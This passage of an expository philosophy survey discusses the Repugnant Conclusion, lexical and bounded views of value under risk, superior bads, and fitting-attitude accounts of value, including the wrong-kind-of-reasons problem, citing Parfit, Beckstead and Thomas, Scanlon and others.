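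Some philosophers accept the conclusion. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) reports that many of them suspect it seems repugnant only because we underestimate how good a life barely worth living is. This explanation is harder to believe for Parfit's single-life version, which compares a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, because he describes the drab life in some detail. If a year of ecstasy is worth 100 and a drab year is worth 1, the century is worth 10,000 and the drab life overtakes it after 10,000 years, but Parfit denied that it ever would.

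The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a way to reach that conclusion without adding up welfare. The argument starts with ten billion people at welfare level 100 and adds ten billion others at 40. The newcomers have good lives and harm nobody, so the outcome seems no worse. The next step moves all twenty billion to 75, which is better than the mixed population because average welfare and equality are both higher. If all these populations are comparable, twenty billion people at 75 must be better than ten billion at 100. Repeating the two moves eventually leads to lives barely worth living. To avoid the conclusion, we therefore have to reject one of these moves as well as additivity.

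### From experiences to lives, and from lives to populations

If some number of wonderful lives is better than any number of drab ones, the Repugnant Conclusion is false. If a century of ecstasy is better than any number of drab years, the Drab Eternity would not be the better life. But Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that superiority may hold at one step, such as comparing years within a life, without holding at another, such as comparing lives within a population.

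Suppose that drab years add less and less to a life, so that no drab life is worth more than 10, while the Century of Ecstasy is worth 10,000. The century is then better than the Drab Eternity. But if we add up welfare across people, two thousand drab lives worth 9 each total 18,000, which is more than one Century of Ecstasy, so the Repugnant Conclusion still follows.

If instead years add up within a life, and superiority holds only between lives with high welfare and lives with very low welfare, we avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But a drab life of a million years then has a welfare of a million, so it is better than the century.

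A lexical view can block both results. Thornley gives an example in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, where each life has one score for higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. We add up each score across people and rank outcomes by their total for higher goods, using the total for lower goods only to break ties. If a wonderful life is (10, 90) and a drab life is (0, 1), ten billion wonderful lives total (100 billion, 900 billion). However many drab lives or drab years we add together, their total for higher goods stays at 0.

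This view also satisfies Separability, the Independence condition applied to populations. How two populations compare never depends on people who exist and are equally well off in both. But the view is severe, because it implies that one person at (1, 0) outranks a trillion people at (0, 80), even if the trillion have long and very pleasant lives.

### Limits on the value of extra lives

A less severe approach limits the value that extra lives can add. Thomas Hurka proposed in 1983 that an additional good life adds more value to a small population than to a large one. Suppose, for example, that n billion lives at welfare w are worth w × n/(n + 10). Ten billion lives at welfare 100 are then worth 50, while lives at welfare 1 are worth less than 1 in total, however many there are.

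In 1991 Theodore Sider described, but did not endorse, another rule. It ranks the good lives from best to worst and gives each a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the fraction is one half, ten billion lives at 100 are worth almost 200, and no number of lives at 1 is worth more than 2. But the rule favours inequality. Two lives at 50 are worth 50 + 25 = 75, while one at 90 and one at 10 are worth 90 + 5 = 95.

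Limits of this kind violate Separability. Baker (2024), in *Non-Archimedean population axiologies*, objects that the value of adding a person today shouldn't depend on how many people lived in the ancient Persian Empire. On the formula above, that value does depend on how many people have already lived. If ten billion people have already lived at level 100, another billion at that level add about 2.4 to the value of the world, but if ninety billion have, the same billion add only about 0.1.

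Baker has a stronger objection, about bad lives. It is hard to believe that a miserable life matters less because many other people are miserable, so we might limit only the total value of good lives. Suppose a planet has ten billion wonderful lives, worth 50 in total, and one slightly bad life, worth −1. The planet is clearly good. But if God creates a hundred such planets, with no contact between them, the wonderful lives are worth about 99 in total and the bad ones −100. The universe is now bad, and each further planet makes it worse, although each would be good by itself. We could avoid this by also limiting the total disvalue of bad lives, as Sider's rule does. But then a billion more lives of torture would make almost no difference to the value of a universe that already contained enough of them.

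Critical-level views keep simple addition but count a life as making the outcome better only if its welfare is above some level. If the level is 5, each life at 1 counts as −4, so a hundred such lives come to −400. Three lives of terrible suffering at −100 each come to only −315, so the hundred lives are worse. Gustaf Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name unfair because people who hold such a view would also regret the suffering lives, but he could not see how the view could be true.

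### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

In the same paper Parfit defended a strong form of lexical superiority, and he had to answer a spectrum argument. The argument starts with a series of populations in which the quality of life falls very slightly at each step while the number of people rises enormously. Each population seems better than the one before, so by transitivity the last, whose members have lives barely worth living, is better than the first.

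According to Fanciullo's *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Parfit answers that populations that differ in quality are often only imprecisely comparable. Some comparisons in the chain of improvements are then hard cases, so the chain breaks even though transitivity holds.

Broome thinks Parfit's argument contains a fallacy, so there may be no paradox for imprecision to solve. Such an argument can fail if its steps keep shrinking. Welfare could fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and so on forever without reaching 50. Thornley's version avoids this problem by assuming that a finite series of slight changes, such as one more second of pain, connects any wonderful life with any drab one.

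Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz raise a different objection, that the imprecision would have to be of an unusual kind. Thornley illustrates the objection with two job contracts, one for 40 hours a week and one for 39 hours and 59 minutes. At the same salary, the longer week is worse. A somewhat higher salary for the longer week may make the contracts hard to compare, and a much higher one makes the longer week better. Adding people would have to work differently, because at some point in the series extra lives could turn the larger population from worse into hard to compare, but no number of them could make it better than even a single life of slightly higher quality.

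Defenders of lexical views can reply, much as Carlson did, that the series must contain one large drop in value, perhaps where an extra second of pain makes a life stop being meaningful or autonomous. Thornley answers that this only hides the difficulty, since we still have to believe that one second can matter so much. His answer is convincing about pain but less so about autonomy, which a person might lose through one decision.

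### The same problem without higher goods

We could avoid these difficulties by holding that enough lives barely worth living can always outweigh any number of wonderful ones. Thornley argues that this Archimedean view has a similar problem, because it still ranks one good life above any number of bad ones.

Adding pain one second at a time to a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows will eventually make the life bad. If every life is good, bad or exactly neutral, the life must stop being good at some particular second. One life without that second of pain is better than a trillion lives with it.

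An Archimedean can avoid such a sharp boundary by saying that a range of lives is neither good, bad nor exactly neutral, and that adding one of them to a population makes the result hard to compare with the original. But then, given some plausible assumptions, a large enough population of these lives would be no worse than the best heaven we can imagine and no better than the worst hell.

Baker replies that the lexical view is worse off. Any number of good things is, unsurprisingly, better than any number of things that aren't good, so zero is a natural place for a break. A lexical view needs a further break between two lives that are both good, or both bad. This seems right, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that a single second takes a life across zero.

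### A small chance of a higher good

In practice we rarely know what our choices will lead to, and a strict lexical view then has a problem of its own. Suppose we can choose between a trillion units of a lower good for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of one unit of a higher good. The usual way to deal with chance is to multiply each amount by its probability, which gives these expected amounts:

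| | Higher good | Lower good |
|---|---|---|
| Certain benefit | 0 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| One-in-a-billion chance | 0.000000001 | 0 |

Because the higher good comes first, the option with the tiny chance of it is better, even if that chance is one in a trillion trillion. The lower good matters only when two options offer exactly the same expected amount of the higher good, which almost never happens. Someone who accepted this view could spend a lifetime pursuing remote chances of great art and never have a reason to relieve a headache.

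In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers three policies for someone deciding whether to give money to an art school or to a charity for people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose a masterpiece is better than any amount of poverty relief.

- If any chance of a masterpiece is enough, nearly all charitable money should go to art, since training almost anyone has some chance of producing one.
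- If only certainty is enough, the superiority of masterpieces never affects a decision, because no donation is certain to produce one.
- If the chance has to reach some threshold, our verdict can depend on whether we consider gifts one at a time or together.

A threshold can lead to conflicting conclusions depending on whether gifts are considered separately or together. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and two artists need $10,000 each. Each has a 9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece if supported. Considered separately, neither gift reaches the threshold, so both amounts should go to the poor. But if the chances are independent, supporting both artists gives about a 17 per cent chance of at least one masterpiece, so the whole $20,000 should go to them.

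We could apply the threshold to everything a person does rather than to each gift. Huemer objects that if juries applied a strict ban on punishing the innocent in this way, the evidence they needed to convict would depend on how many trials their members had sat on before. He concludes that we should give up lexical priority and assign every reason a finite weight, which we can multiply by its probability.

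*Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues instead that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that the natural proposal to ignore very small chances would make us indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of something bad and an equal risk of something far worse.

Ignoring small chances also leads back to the Repugnant Conclusion, by an argument from Nebel that Barrington discusses. Suppose we could either give a billion possible people mediocre lives, or choose a thousand of them at random to have wonderful lives and never create the rest. Under the random choice, each has a one-in-a-million chance of a wonderful life. If we ignore a chance that small, the mediocre life is better for each of them. If what is better for everyone is better overall, a billion mediocre lives are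 better than a thousand wonderful ones. With more possible people, the same reasoning works for any number of wonderful lives. To resist the argument, we have to deny either that the choice that is better for each possible person must be better overall, or that existing can be better for someone than never existing.

### What a bounded value function costs

We can also deal with small chances by multiplying values by probabilities. In the previous section, a concert was worth 5, and crosswords never added up to more than 4. A one-in-a-billion chance of a concert is then worth 0.000000005, far less than a single crossword, which is worth 2. A certain concert still outranks any number of crosswords, and so does an 80 per cent chance of a concert, since 80 per cent of 5 is 4. Below 80 per cent, enough crosswords are better. This threshold follows from the values, so we don't have to choose it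 arbitrarily.

This works because the value of crosswords is bounded, meaning it has an upper limit. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show what is wrong with such limits. Imagine that you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9 per cent chance of working. You accept, and the devil then offers a hundred years, with the probability again reduced by 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years, with less than one chance in 10<sup>21</sup> of working, and you die that night.

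Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems much worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, be timid or give up transitivity. On a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any given certain payoff. On a timid theory, even an arbitrarily large increase in the payoff sometimes fails to make up for a slight drop in its probability. Ranking options by expected value is reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded.

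Timidity is implausible even without tiny probabilities. Suppose ten billion years of happy life come very close to the upper limit of a bounded value function, and consider two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The extra second of misery can count for more than all the extra happy years, which would make the first bet better.

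Bounded value also makes our choices depend on remote facts. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, the world's total value may be so close to the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing.

Even with a limit on value, a long shot can sometimes be the better choice. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory on which the past was terrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, and helping everyone now alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to choose an act that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, than to choose one that would help everyone if the past was good.

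Recklessness has problems of its own besides favouring tiny chances. It allows gambles that are better than every one of their possible results, so whatever result you got, you would want to exchange it for another try. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, given modest assumptions, anyone who is reckless must prefer any chance of an infinitely good outcome to any certain, finitely good one. A strict lexical view gives higher goods the same priority without describing them as infinite.

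Which drawback is easier to accept may depend on the good. The value one person gets from hearing concerts could plausibly have a limit, but a limit on the value of rescuing people from poverty would be much stranger, because each person rescued gains as much as the one before.

### When the superior item is a bad

Knutsson distinguishes three kinds of superiority: of some goods over other goods, of some bads over other bads, and of bads over goods. Many people find the last two more plausible than the first, especially for extreme suffering. They may think that enough lives of agony are worse than any number of lives with slightly more discomfort than pleasure, or that nothing good could make up for the agony.

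Baker argues that it is hard to accept superior goods without superior bads. Suppose a thousand heavenly lives are better than any number of barely good ones. Enough barely good lives can outweigh any number of barely bad ones, so the thousand heavenly lives can too. If agony isn't a superior bad, then for any number of hellish lives, some number of barely bad lives is worse. A thousand heavenly lives would then outweigh any number of hellish lives, which is very hard to believe.

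Accepting superior bads instead means accepting a break somewhere on a scale of pain. Baker imagines a series of lives that contain only pain, starting with a long life of agony and ending with one second of barely noticeable pain. Each life is either half a second shorter than the one before or very slightly less painful. On this view, at some point in the series, no number of lives of one kind would be worse than a single life of the kind just before it. Ten billion lives of almost unbearable pain might then be no worse than one life of slightly greater pain.

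If agony is a superior bad and there are no superior goods, enough hellish lives make a population bad, however many heavenly lives it also contains. Baker shows that this view, combined with Separability, implies that a population of ten trillion heavenly lives and one hellish life is not good. Since the future will probably contain many hellish lives, the view also seems to imply that a painless extinction now would be better.

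Chance makes superior bads harder to accept as well. If no amount of good makes up for one hellish life, a one-in-a-billion risk of one more such life is enough to outweigh any certain benefit, and nearly everything we do carries some such risk. A limit on how bad suffering can be would avoid this, but Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness especially implausible. If nothing can be worse than −100 and a million years of torment are worth −99.9, then a 99 per cent chance of a trillion years of torment is no worse than −99, which makes it better than a million years of torment for certain.

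## Explaining value by the responses that fit it

People can agree that pleasure and knowledge are good, and even on how to weigh them, without knowing what it is for something to be good. One way to explain this is to start with more specific values. A person is admirable if they merit admiration, and an act is shameful if whoever did it ought to feel ashamed. Being admirable is not the same as being admired, because people sometimes admire bullies.

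Philosophers call a response fitting when its object merits it. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Christopher Howard treats it as close to a platitude that people are admirable exactly when it is fitting to admire them. A fitting-attitude account adds that they are admirable because it is fitting to admire them, and not the other way round.

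The general version of the account applies this to value simpliciter. An outcome is good because it is fitting for anyone to value it, and it has final value if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. "Valuing" here covers many favourable responses, such as wanting, choosing, enjoying or being glad of something. If it is good that the forest didn't burn down, it is fitting to be glad of this, even if nobody is. The word "anyone" matters because some responses are fitting only for certain people. Shame at a shameful act is fitting for the person who did it, and perhaps for those close to them, but not for strangers.

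Nearly everyone agrees that a warm bath is good because it is pleasant. On a fitting-attitude account, the pleasantness makes the bath fitting to value, and being good just is being fitting to value. On a more familiar view, the pleasantness makes the bath good, and its goodness then makes it fitting to value. The two views disagree about the order of explanation, but both allow exactly the same baths to be good, so we can't tell which view is right from a list of good things.

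### From correct love to reasons

Brentano's *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1902), the English translation of a lecture he gave in Vienna in 1889, explains goodness by comparing it with truth. We can affirm or reject a claim, and we can love or hate a thing. In each case, one of the two responses is right. "Love" here covers every favourable feeling from mild liking to firm choice. A claim is true if it is right to affirm it, and a thing is good if it is right to love it.

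Brentano denied that loving something makes it good, since misers come to love money for its own sake. He thought that some feelings are blind impulses, while others are experienced as correct. If another species disliked the flavours we enjoy, we would call that a difference in taste. But if it loved error for its own sake and hated insight, we would call its feelings absurd. This is good evidence that some feelings are more than matters of taste. But it doesn't show that correct love is more basic than goodness, since we might find those feelings absurd because we already think insight is good.

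In his review, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), Moore ranked Brentano's book above every other discussion of the principles of ethics he knew, and praised Brentano for making goodness independent of what anyone happens to feel. But Moore argued that being worthy of love and being good don't even belong to the same things. Beautiful objects are worthy of love, yet he thought they have little or no value if nobody is aware of them.

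This objection is less serious if different responses fit different things. It may be fitting to admire a vase, or to enjoy looking at it, but not to want it to exist for its own sake where nobody will ever see it. Only a fitting desire of this kind would show that the vase's existence is a good outcome. Brentano's word "love" is too broad to distinguish this desire from admiration or enjoyment.

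Other philosophers also defined goodness in this way. Five years before Brentano's lecture, Sidgwick explained the ultimately good as what we would desire to exist if our desires were in harmony with reason. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, also quote C. D. Broad, who suggested in 1930 that a good thing may be a fitting object of desire for any mind with an adequate idea of the thing's non-ethical features.

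Ewing gave the account its fullest early defence. He defined "good" as "fitting object of a pro attitude", and counted choice, desire, liking, pursuit, approval and admiration as pro-attitudes. Since different attitudes fit different things, he concluded that "good" has several senses. He explained fittingness as a kind of "ought", but not the "ought" of moral duty, since pleasure is good even if nobody has a moral duty to favour it. Moore had defined what we ought to do in terms of what is good, and Ewing reversed this by defining what is good in terms of how we ought to respond.

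Ross had objected that we admire a thing for its goodness. Ewing replied that we admire it for its ordinary qualities. We can admire someone for running into a burning house to save a child without first thinking that this was good and then admiring its goodness.

According to a friend's notes from 1949, Wittgenstein complained that good, right and admire are all vague, and compared Ewing's definition to moulding a ball out of three pieces of mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that it is still informative to learn how three vague notions fit together. They are right, because the philosophical dispute is about which notion comes first, not how precise any of them is.

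The account then received little attention for several decades, until Scanlon revived it in 1998 in terms of reasons. On his "buck-passing" account, to be valuable is to have other properties that provide reasons for favourable responses. For example, a scientific discovery may be valuable because it sheds light on the causes of cancer. The name reflects the idea that this fact, rather than the discovery's value, is the reason to applaud it.

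In *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, Scanlon (2023) explains that he found it implausible that a single property, goodness, is our reason for promoting all the different things that have it. He also wanted to allow for responses other than promotion, since we have reason to preserve, admire or imitate some valuable things. He suspects that philosophers came to think of the good only as something to promote because of hedonism, and because Moore thought morality was concerned only with producing the best consequences.

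### Whether value is itself a reason

Scanlon's positive thesis is that whenever something is valuable, it is valuable because there are reasons to value it. His negative thesis is that its being valuable is not itself one of those reasons.

The positive thesis does not require the negative one. Rabinowicz (2013), in *Value*, points out that if something is valuable, this is at least evidence that we ought to favour it. Suppose a colleague you trust tells you that a discovery is valuable but not why. You then have some reason to welcome it, even if its value consists entirely in other reasons that you don't yet know. But its value doesn't add to those other reasons, just as having three reasons to visit a museum is not itself a fourth reason to go.

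The negative thesis does not require the positive one either. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, Daniel Jacobson observes that a hedonist can think a bath's pleasantness is the only reason to take it, since counting its goodness as a second reason would count the same thing twice. But this hedonist need not think that goodness consists in reasons, or in anything to do with our responses.

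Scanlon himself now accepts exceptions to the negative thesis. A carpenter chooses a good hammer because it has the right weight and balance and a smooth handle. Someone buying the hammer as a present for the carpenter won't use it. Their reason to choose it is that it has the properties a carpenter has reason to want, which on Scanlon's account is what it is to be a good hammer.

Courage is similar. A brave person usually acts because of what is at stake, not because courage is valuable. But the value of courage can be a reason to honour brave people or to bring up children to be brave. These examples do not affect the positive thesis, because Scanlon still explains the value of hammers and courage in terms of reasons.

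### Three rival views

Moore held that goodness can't be explained in other terms. His followers can still explain why it is fitting to value good things, either because the things are good or because valuing them is good. Moore's review of Brentano suggests the second explanation, since Moore thought the "rightness" that Brentano found in correct love was really goodness. Thomas Hurka has defended a similar view, that loving what is good is good in itself.

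Many fitting responses seem worthless, which makes it hard to explain fitting responses by the value of having them. It is fitting to be bored by a boring speech, but it isn't obvious that being bored by it has any value. The same is true of envying the enviable and being disgusted by the disgusting. Fitting-attitude accounts and the other form of Moore's view more plausibly explain these responses by what their objects are like.

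Subjectivists, by contrast, explain value by the responses people actually have, or would have in circumstances we can describe without words like "should". On a simple version, a joke is funny if it amuses normal people in normal conditions. On a more careful version, a person is admirable if everyone who knew all the facts and thought about them enough would admire that person. On a fitting-attitude account, even these responses can be mistaken. A miser might know every fact about money and still love it for its own sake. If we were all like that, this kind of subjectivist would have to say that money is good for its own sake, but we can still ask whether it merits such love.

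A fitting-attitude account can also be subjectivist. For example, someone holds both views if they say that it is fitting to value whatever it is rational to value, and then explain rationality by how people would respond if they were fully informed and consistent.

John McDowell and David Wiggins defended the no-priority view, on which values and the responses to them depend on each other, so neither explains the other. We can't say what is funny without mentioning amusement, or what amusement is without mentioning the funny. This seems more plausible for some responses than others. Resentment may just be anger at someone for having done wrong, so we would need the idea of wrongness to understand it. Amusement seems easier to understand by itself. Howard adds that supporters of this view must accept without explanation that what is funny and what merits amusement always coincide, unless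 they can explain both in terms of something else.

### Reasons or fittingness

Scanlon and his followers explain what it is fitting to value by what there is sufficient reason to value. In *Fittingness First*, Conor McHugh and Way argue that reasons should instead be explained by fittingness. Their main reason is that a threat or a bribe can give someone a reason to value a worthless thing without making it fitting to value that thing.

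Starting with reasons is attractive partly because we already need them to explain what people ought to do. McHugh and Way therefore try to explain reasons in terms of fittingness. They propose that a reason for a response is a premise of good reasoning that leads from fitting responses to that response. Suppose you promised to meet a friend for lunch, and you reason from the belief that you promised to an intention to go. The belief is fitting because it is true, and the reasoning is good, so your promise is a reason to go.

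The starting point has to be fitting because good reasoning can begin from a mistake. If you believe that the moon orbits the earth and that it is made of cheese, you can correctly infer that something made of cheese orbits the earth. But the fact that the moon orbits the earth is no reason to believe that conclusion, because your other starting belief is false.

McHugh and Way first suggest that reasoning is good if it takes us from fitting responses to further fitting responses, other things being equal. The qualification allows for exceptions, such as when you could save a life by missing lunch. But this counts too much reasoning as good, including moving from "grass is green" to "79 is prime", since the conclusion is true whatever we start from. McHugh and Way therefore add that we must be able to reach the conclusion by reasoning in a way that is sensitive to whether the step is good.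 Nobody could do that in the example about 79 without already knowing that 79 is prime.

This account of reasons also explains why a respect in which something is good is always a reason to value it. If travel is good because it broadens the mind, then we can reason from the fact that it broadens the mind to a fitting desire to travel.

Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or fittingness first*, defends the reasons-based version and discusses McHugh and Way's claim that only their view explains an important limit on reasons, namely that something can be a reason for you to respond in some way only if you could respond on that basis. It is not clear that reasons are limited in this way. In an example from Mark Schroeder, Nate loves surprise parties but hates parties he expects. If there is a surprise party for him next door, this seems to be a reason for him to go there. But he couldn't go for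 that reason, since knowing about the party would ruin it for him.

The reasons-based version also makes it easy to distinguish what is good in one respect from what is good overall. If an outcome contains more pleasure but less knowledge than we might have had, there is some reason to favour it, but perhaps not enough. Rowland uses the difference between some reason and sufficient reason to explain the two kinds of judgment. McHugh and Way can instead say that it is fitting to value the outcome for its pleasure but not fitting to value it overall. This works too, but we then need to understand what it is to value something in one respect.

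Some philosophers say they have no grasp of fittingness except through reasons. McHugh and Way point to belief, which is correct when it is true, whatever we might gain by believing something else. Ewing thought fittingness was a kind of "ought". Howard (2023), in *Notes to Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, mentions Selim Berker's argument that it belongs to a third category, distinct from both "oughts" and values. If Berker is right, we can't assume that everything we know about duties also applies to fitting responses.

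### Values tied to human emotions

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson defend a more limited account, which covers only values closely connected with basic human emotions. The shameful merits shame, the funny merits amusement and the fearsome merits fear. D'Arms and Jacobson leave open whether the goodness of pleasure or of a just society has anything to do with our responses.

They restrict the account partly because we can recognise these emotions without using the values we want to explain. Babies laugh before they have any idea of what is funny, and we can identify fear without deciding whether its object deserves it. Approval is different. Jacobson asks what it is to approve of an outcome except to think it good, perhaps with some warm feeling. If that is all approval is, saying that good outcomes merit approval explains very little.

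The restricted account also avoids the problems of two simpler theories of humour. If the funny were whatever amuses most people, someone with an unusual sense of humour could never be a better judge than the majority. If it were whatever is incongruous, a snowstorm at a summer wedding would have to be funny, even if nothing about it is amusing.

Jacobson finds it plausible that some values depend on human responses in this way while others, perhaps including goodness, do not. If so, the account would matter much less for ranking outcomes. Someone could accept everything D'Arms and Jacobson say about shame and amusement and still agree with Moore that the goodness of an outcome has no further explanation.

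### Does the general account earn its keep?

Defenders of the general account claim that it explains why value and fitting responses go together: every good thing is fitting to value because being good consists in being fitting to value. They claim it also explains why we should care about what is good, which critics thought Moore had left mysterious. But a follower of Moore who thinks that good things are fitting to value because they are good can explain the connection equally well. McHugh and Way also admit that many of the puzzles about what Moore's goodness could be arise for fittingness too.

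The account more plausibly unifies the different kinds of value. On McHugh and Way's proposal, something is good for a person if it is fitting for anyone who rightly cares about that person to value it because they care. This explains how a villain's good health can be good for him but not good simpliciter. If his mother rightly cares about him, it is fitting for her to want him to be healthy, but it may not be fitting for everyone else to be glad that he is.

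A fitting-attitude account can also explain what it is to be good of a kind. A toaster is good if, whenever it is fitting for someone to want a toaster, it is fitting for them to value that one. This formula has trouble with assassins. If it is never fitting to want an assassin, nobody's fitting responses can separate good assassins from bad ones. Scanlon's version does better because it doesn't require anyone to have a genuine reason to want an assassin. We suppose, for the sake of argument, that an employer's aims provide reasons, and ask which assassin those aims would favour.

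Responses may not be varied enough to distinguish every value. Roger Crisp gives the example of grace and delicacy, which are different qualities although the same responses seem to fit both. We could distinguish them by the features that make the responses fitting, such as flowing movement or fine detail. But then the responses alone would not explain how the two values differ, and Rabinowicz doubts that we can always separate those features clearly enough.

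For outcomes, the most important advantage claimed for this account is that it answers Geach, Thomson and others who deny that anything is good simpliciter. McHugh and Way reply that to be good in this sense is to be something that anyone has reason to value for its own sake, or that it is fitting for anyone to value so. Thomson and Geach don't deny that we can understand talk of reasons. So if we can ask whether there is reason for anyone to be sorry that Caesar was murdered, we can ask whether his murder was a bad event.

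This reply shows that the question makes sense, but not that it has an answer. A sceptic could say that Caesar's friends had reason to grieve and his enemies had reason to celebrate, and that no single response was fitting for everyone. To meet this objection, we need examples where one response is fitting for everyone. Other people's relief from agony is a promising one, since it is hard to think of anyone for whom gladness would not be fitting, other things being equal.

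The account also lets pluralists say what the goods on their lists have in common. Each is fitting to value for its own sake. On this account, being fitting to value in this way is what their goodness consists in, not a further feature that makes them good.

### Fitting because good, or good because fitting?

Common sense seems to oppose the account. If someone asks why we should want other people to enjoy themselves, we would naturally answer that enjoyment is good. It would be strange to reverse the explanation and say that enjoyment is good because we should want people to have it. Our attitudes seem to be fitting because they respond to goodness that enjoyment already has.

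A fitting-attitude theorist can agree that enjoyment is good because of how it feels, which is also what makes it fitting to want. Our attitudes don't make it good, because it would be fitting to want enjoyment even if nobody did. The disagreement is only about whether the feeling makes our desire fitting directly or does so by making enjoyment good. Common sense may not settle this, since people who say they want something "because it's good" often mean only that it has some feature worth wanting.

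Howard also replies that the account needs fewer basic properties. Suppose we instead explain fitting admiration by the admirable, fitting shame by the shameful, fitting love by the lovable, and so on. If nothing else explains these values, there are as many basic values as kinds of fitting response. A fitting-attitude theorist needs only the relation of fittingness, together with attitudes such as admiration, shame and love, which everyone already believes exist.

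This is a strong argument against treating every specific value as basic, but a weaker one against Moore. Someone could explain the admirable, the shameful and the lovable in terms of fittingness, and treat only goodness as a further basic notion. Having two basic notions instead of one is still a disadvantage, but a much smaller one, and it may be worth accepting if common sense is right about enjoyment.

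Francesco Orsi and Andrés Garcia have made the protest more precise, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2021) respond to their version in *Explaining value*. Whether a response is fitting depends on the response as well as on its object. It is fitting to admire a brave person, but it need not be fitting to like them, and the difference comes from what admiring and liking are. Yet the value of a brave act seems to depend on the act alone.

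One can answer that the nature of admiration helps to explain what being admirable is, while only a person's courage explains why that person is admirable. This is convincing for the admirable, because nobody could understand it without knowing what admiration is. It is less convincing for the goodness of enjoyment, which we seem able to understand without first deciding whether enjoyment merits desire, gladness or some other response.

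## Objections to fitting-attitude accounts

If being good just is being fitting to value, then something is good if and only if it is fitting to value. A single exception in either direction would refute the account. Critics have proposed exceptions in both directions, and some think the account is circular even if it has no exceptions.

### The demon and the cup of mud

Suppose a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud for its own sake. You seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, and if the demon threatens everyone in the same way, so does everyone else. But the mud is still worthless. This example, a variation on one of Roger Crisp's, is a problem for fitting-attitude accounts like Scanlon's, which explain value in terms of reasons.

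The demon could also threaten to kill anyone who values happiness. We would then lack sufficient reason to value happiness, though it would be just as good. Ordinary life may provide similar cases. In the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on these theories, Jacobson suggests that desiring happiness may make people less likely to be happy. That would be a good reason not to desire happiness, but it wouldn't make happiness undesirable.

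Philosophers call these "reasons of the wrong kind", because they count for or against an attitude without bearing on whether its object has the matching value. Supporters of the account can't rely on this definition, because they want to explain value by reasons and so can't use value to pick out the reasons that matter. Talking about what we ought to value instead doesn't help, since you presumably ought to value the mud if your life depends on it.

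### Is the threat a reason to value the mud?

One reply is that the threat gives you a reason to want to value the mud, and to make yourself value it if you can, but no reason to value it. Persson, in *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, defends this reply by comparing the demon with Pascal's wager, in which God will reward those who believe. The promise of a reward can make you want to believe, and then go to mass or look for evidence, but you can't respond to it simply by believing. Evidence that God exists, by contrast, can lead you directly to the belief.

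Persson concludes that, strictly speaking, a reason for an attitude is something from which we can reason directly to that attitude. The threat and your wish to escape it let you reason to a desire to want the mud, but not to wanting the mud.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think that a reason to want an attitude is also a reason to have it. Persson replies that you can have the first reason without the second. Suppose a demon will punish you unless you desire some mud on Friday of next week. You now have a reason to want to have that desire on Friday, but no reason to desire the mud now. When Friday arrives, though, the threat still seems to count in favour of desiring the mud.

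The comparison with belief may not settle the matter either. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* (2018) argues that we should separate the problem about value from other problems with the same name, and that reasons to believe and reasons to intend differ in this respect.

Rowland (2018), in *The Normative and the Evaluative*, also denies that we have any reason to admire a demon for its own sake, even if it will punish us for not admiring it. But anyone who gives this reply must explain why the threat isn't a reason to admire the demon. A common explanation is that something is a reason for us only if we can respond on the basis of it. People who explain value by reasons can't easily accept this. It would be good for Nate to go to his surprise party, so on their view there must be a reason for him to want to go, even though he couldn't respond to it.

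### Sorting the reasons

Others accept that the threat is a reason to value the mud and look for what sets such reasons apart. Derek Parfit distinguished reasons given by the object of an attitude from those given by the state of having it. The threat concerns what will happen if you value the mud, while a puppy's happiness with companions is a fact about the outcome we want for it.

Nye's *The Wrong Kind of Reasons* traces objections to the proposal that the right kind of reasons for an attitude are facts about its object. If a demon will harm your family unless you admire him, his intention to do so is a fact about him, but it doesn't make him admirable. Jonas Olson therefore suggested excluding every reason that refers to the attitude itself, but this excludes too much. If Allan is so modest that he doesn't care whether we admire him, his indifference to our admiration makes him more admirable.

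Lars Samuelsson's proposal handles both cases by excluding only reasons that depend on the consequences of having the attitude. This rules out the demon's threat, which gives you a reason to admire him because of what happens if you don't, but not Allan's modesty, which has nothing to do with the effects of admiring him.

Guilt is a harder case. A careful driver who kills a pedestrian through no fault of their own isn't blameworthy, but many people would still think the driver had some reason to feel guilty, whether or not the guilt did any good. Samuelsson could say that the reason comes from the value of being the sort of person who feels guilt in such circumstances. But Nye points out that someone can coherently think the opposite, that the guilt is appropriate in itself and that this is why it is good to be such a person. An account of what blameworthiness is has to make sense of that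 opinion, even if it is wrong.

### Offensive jokes

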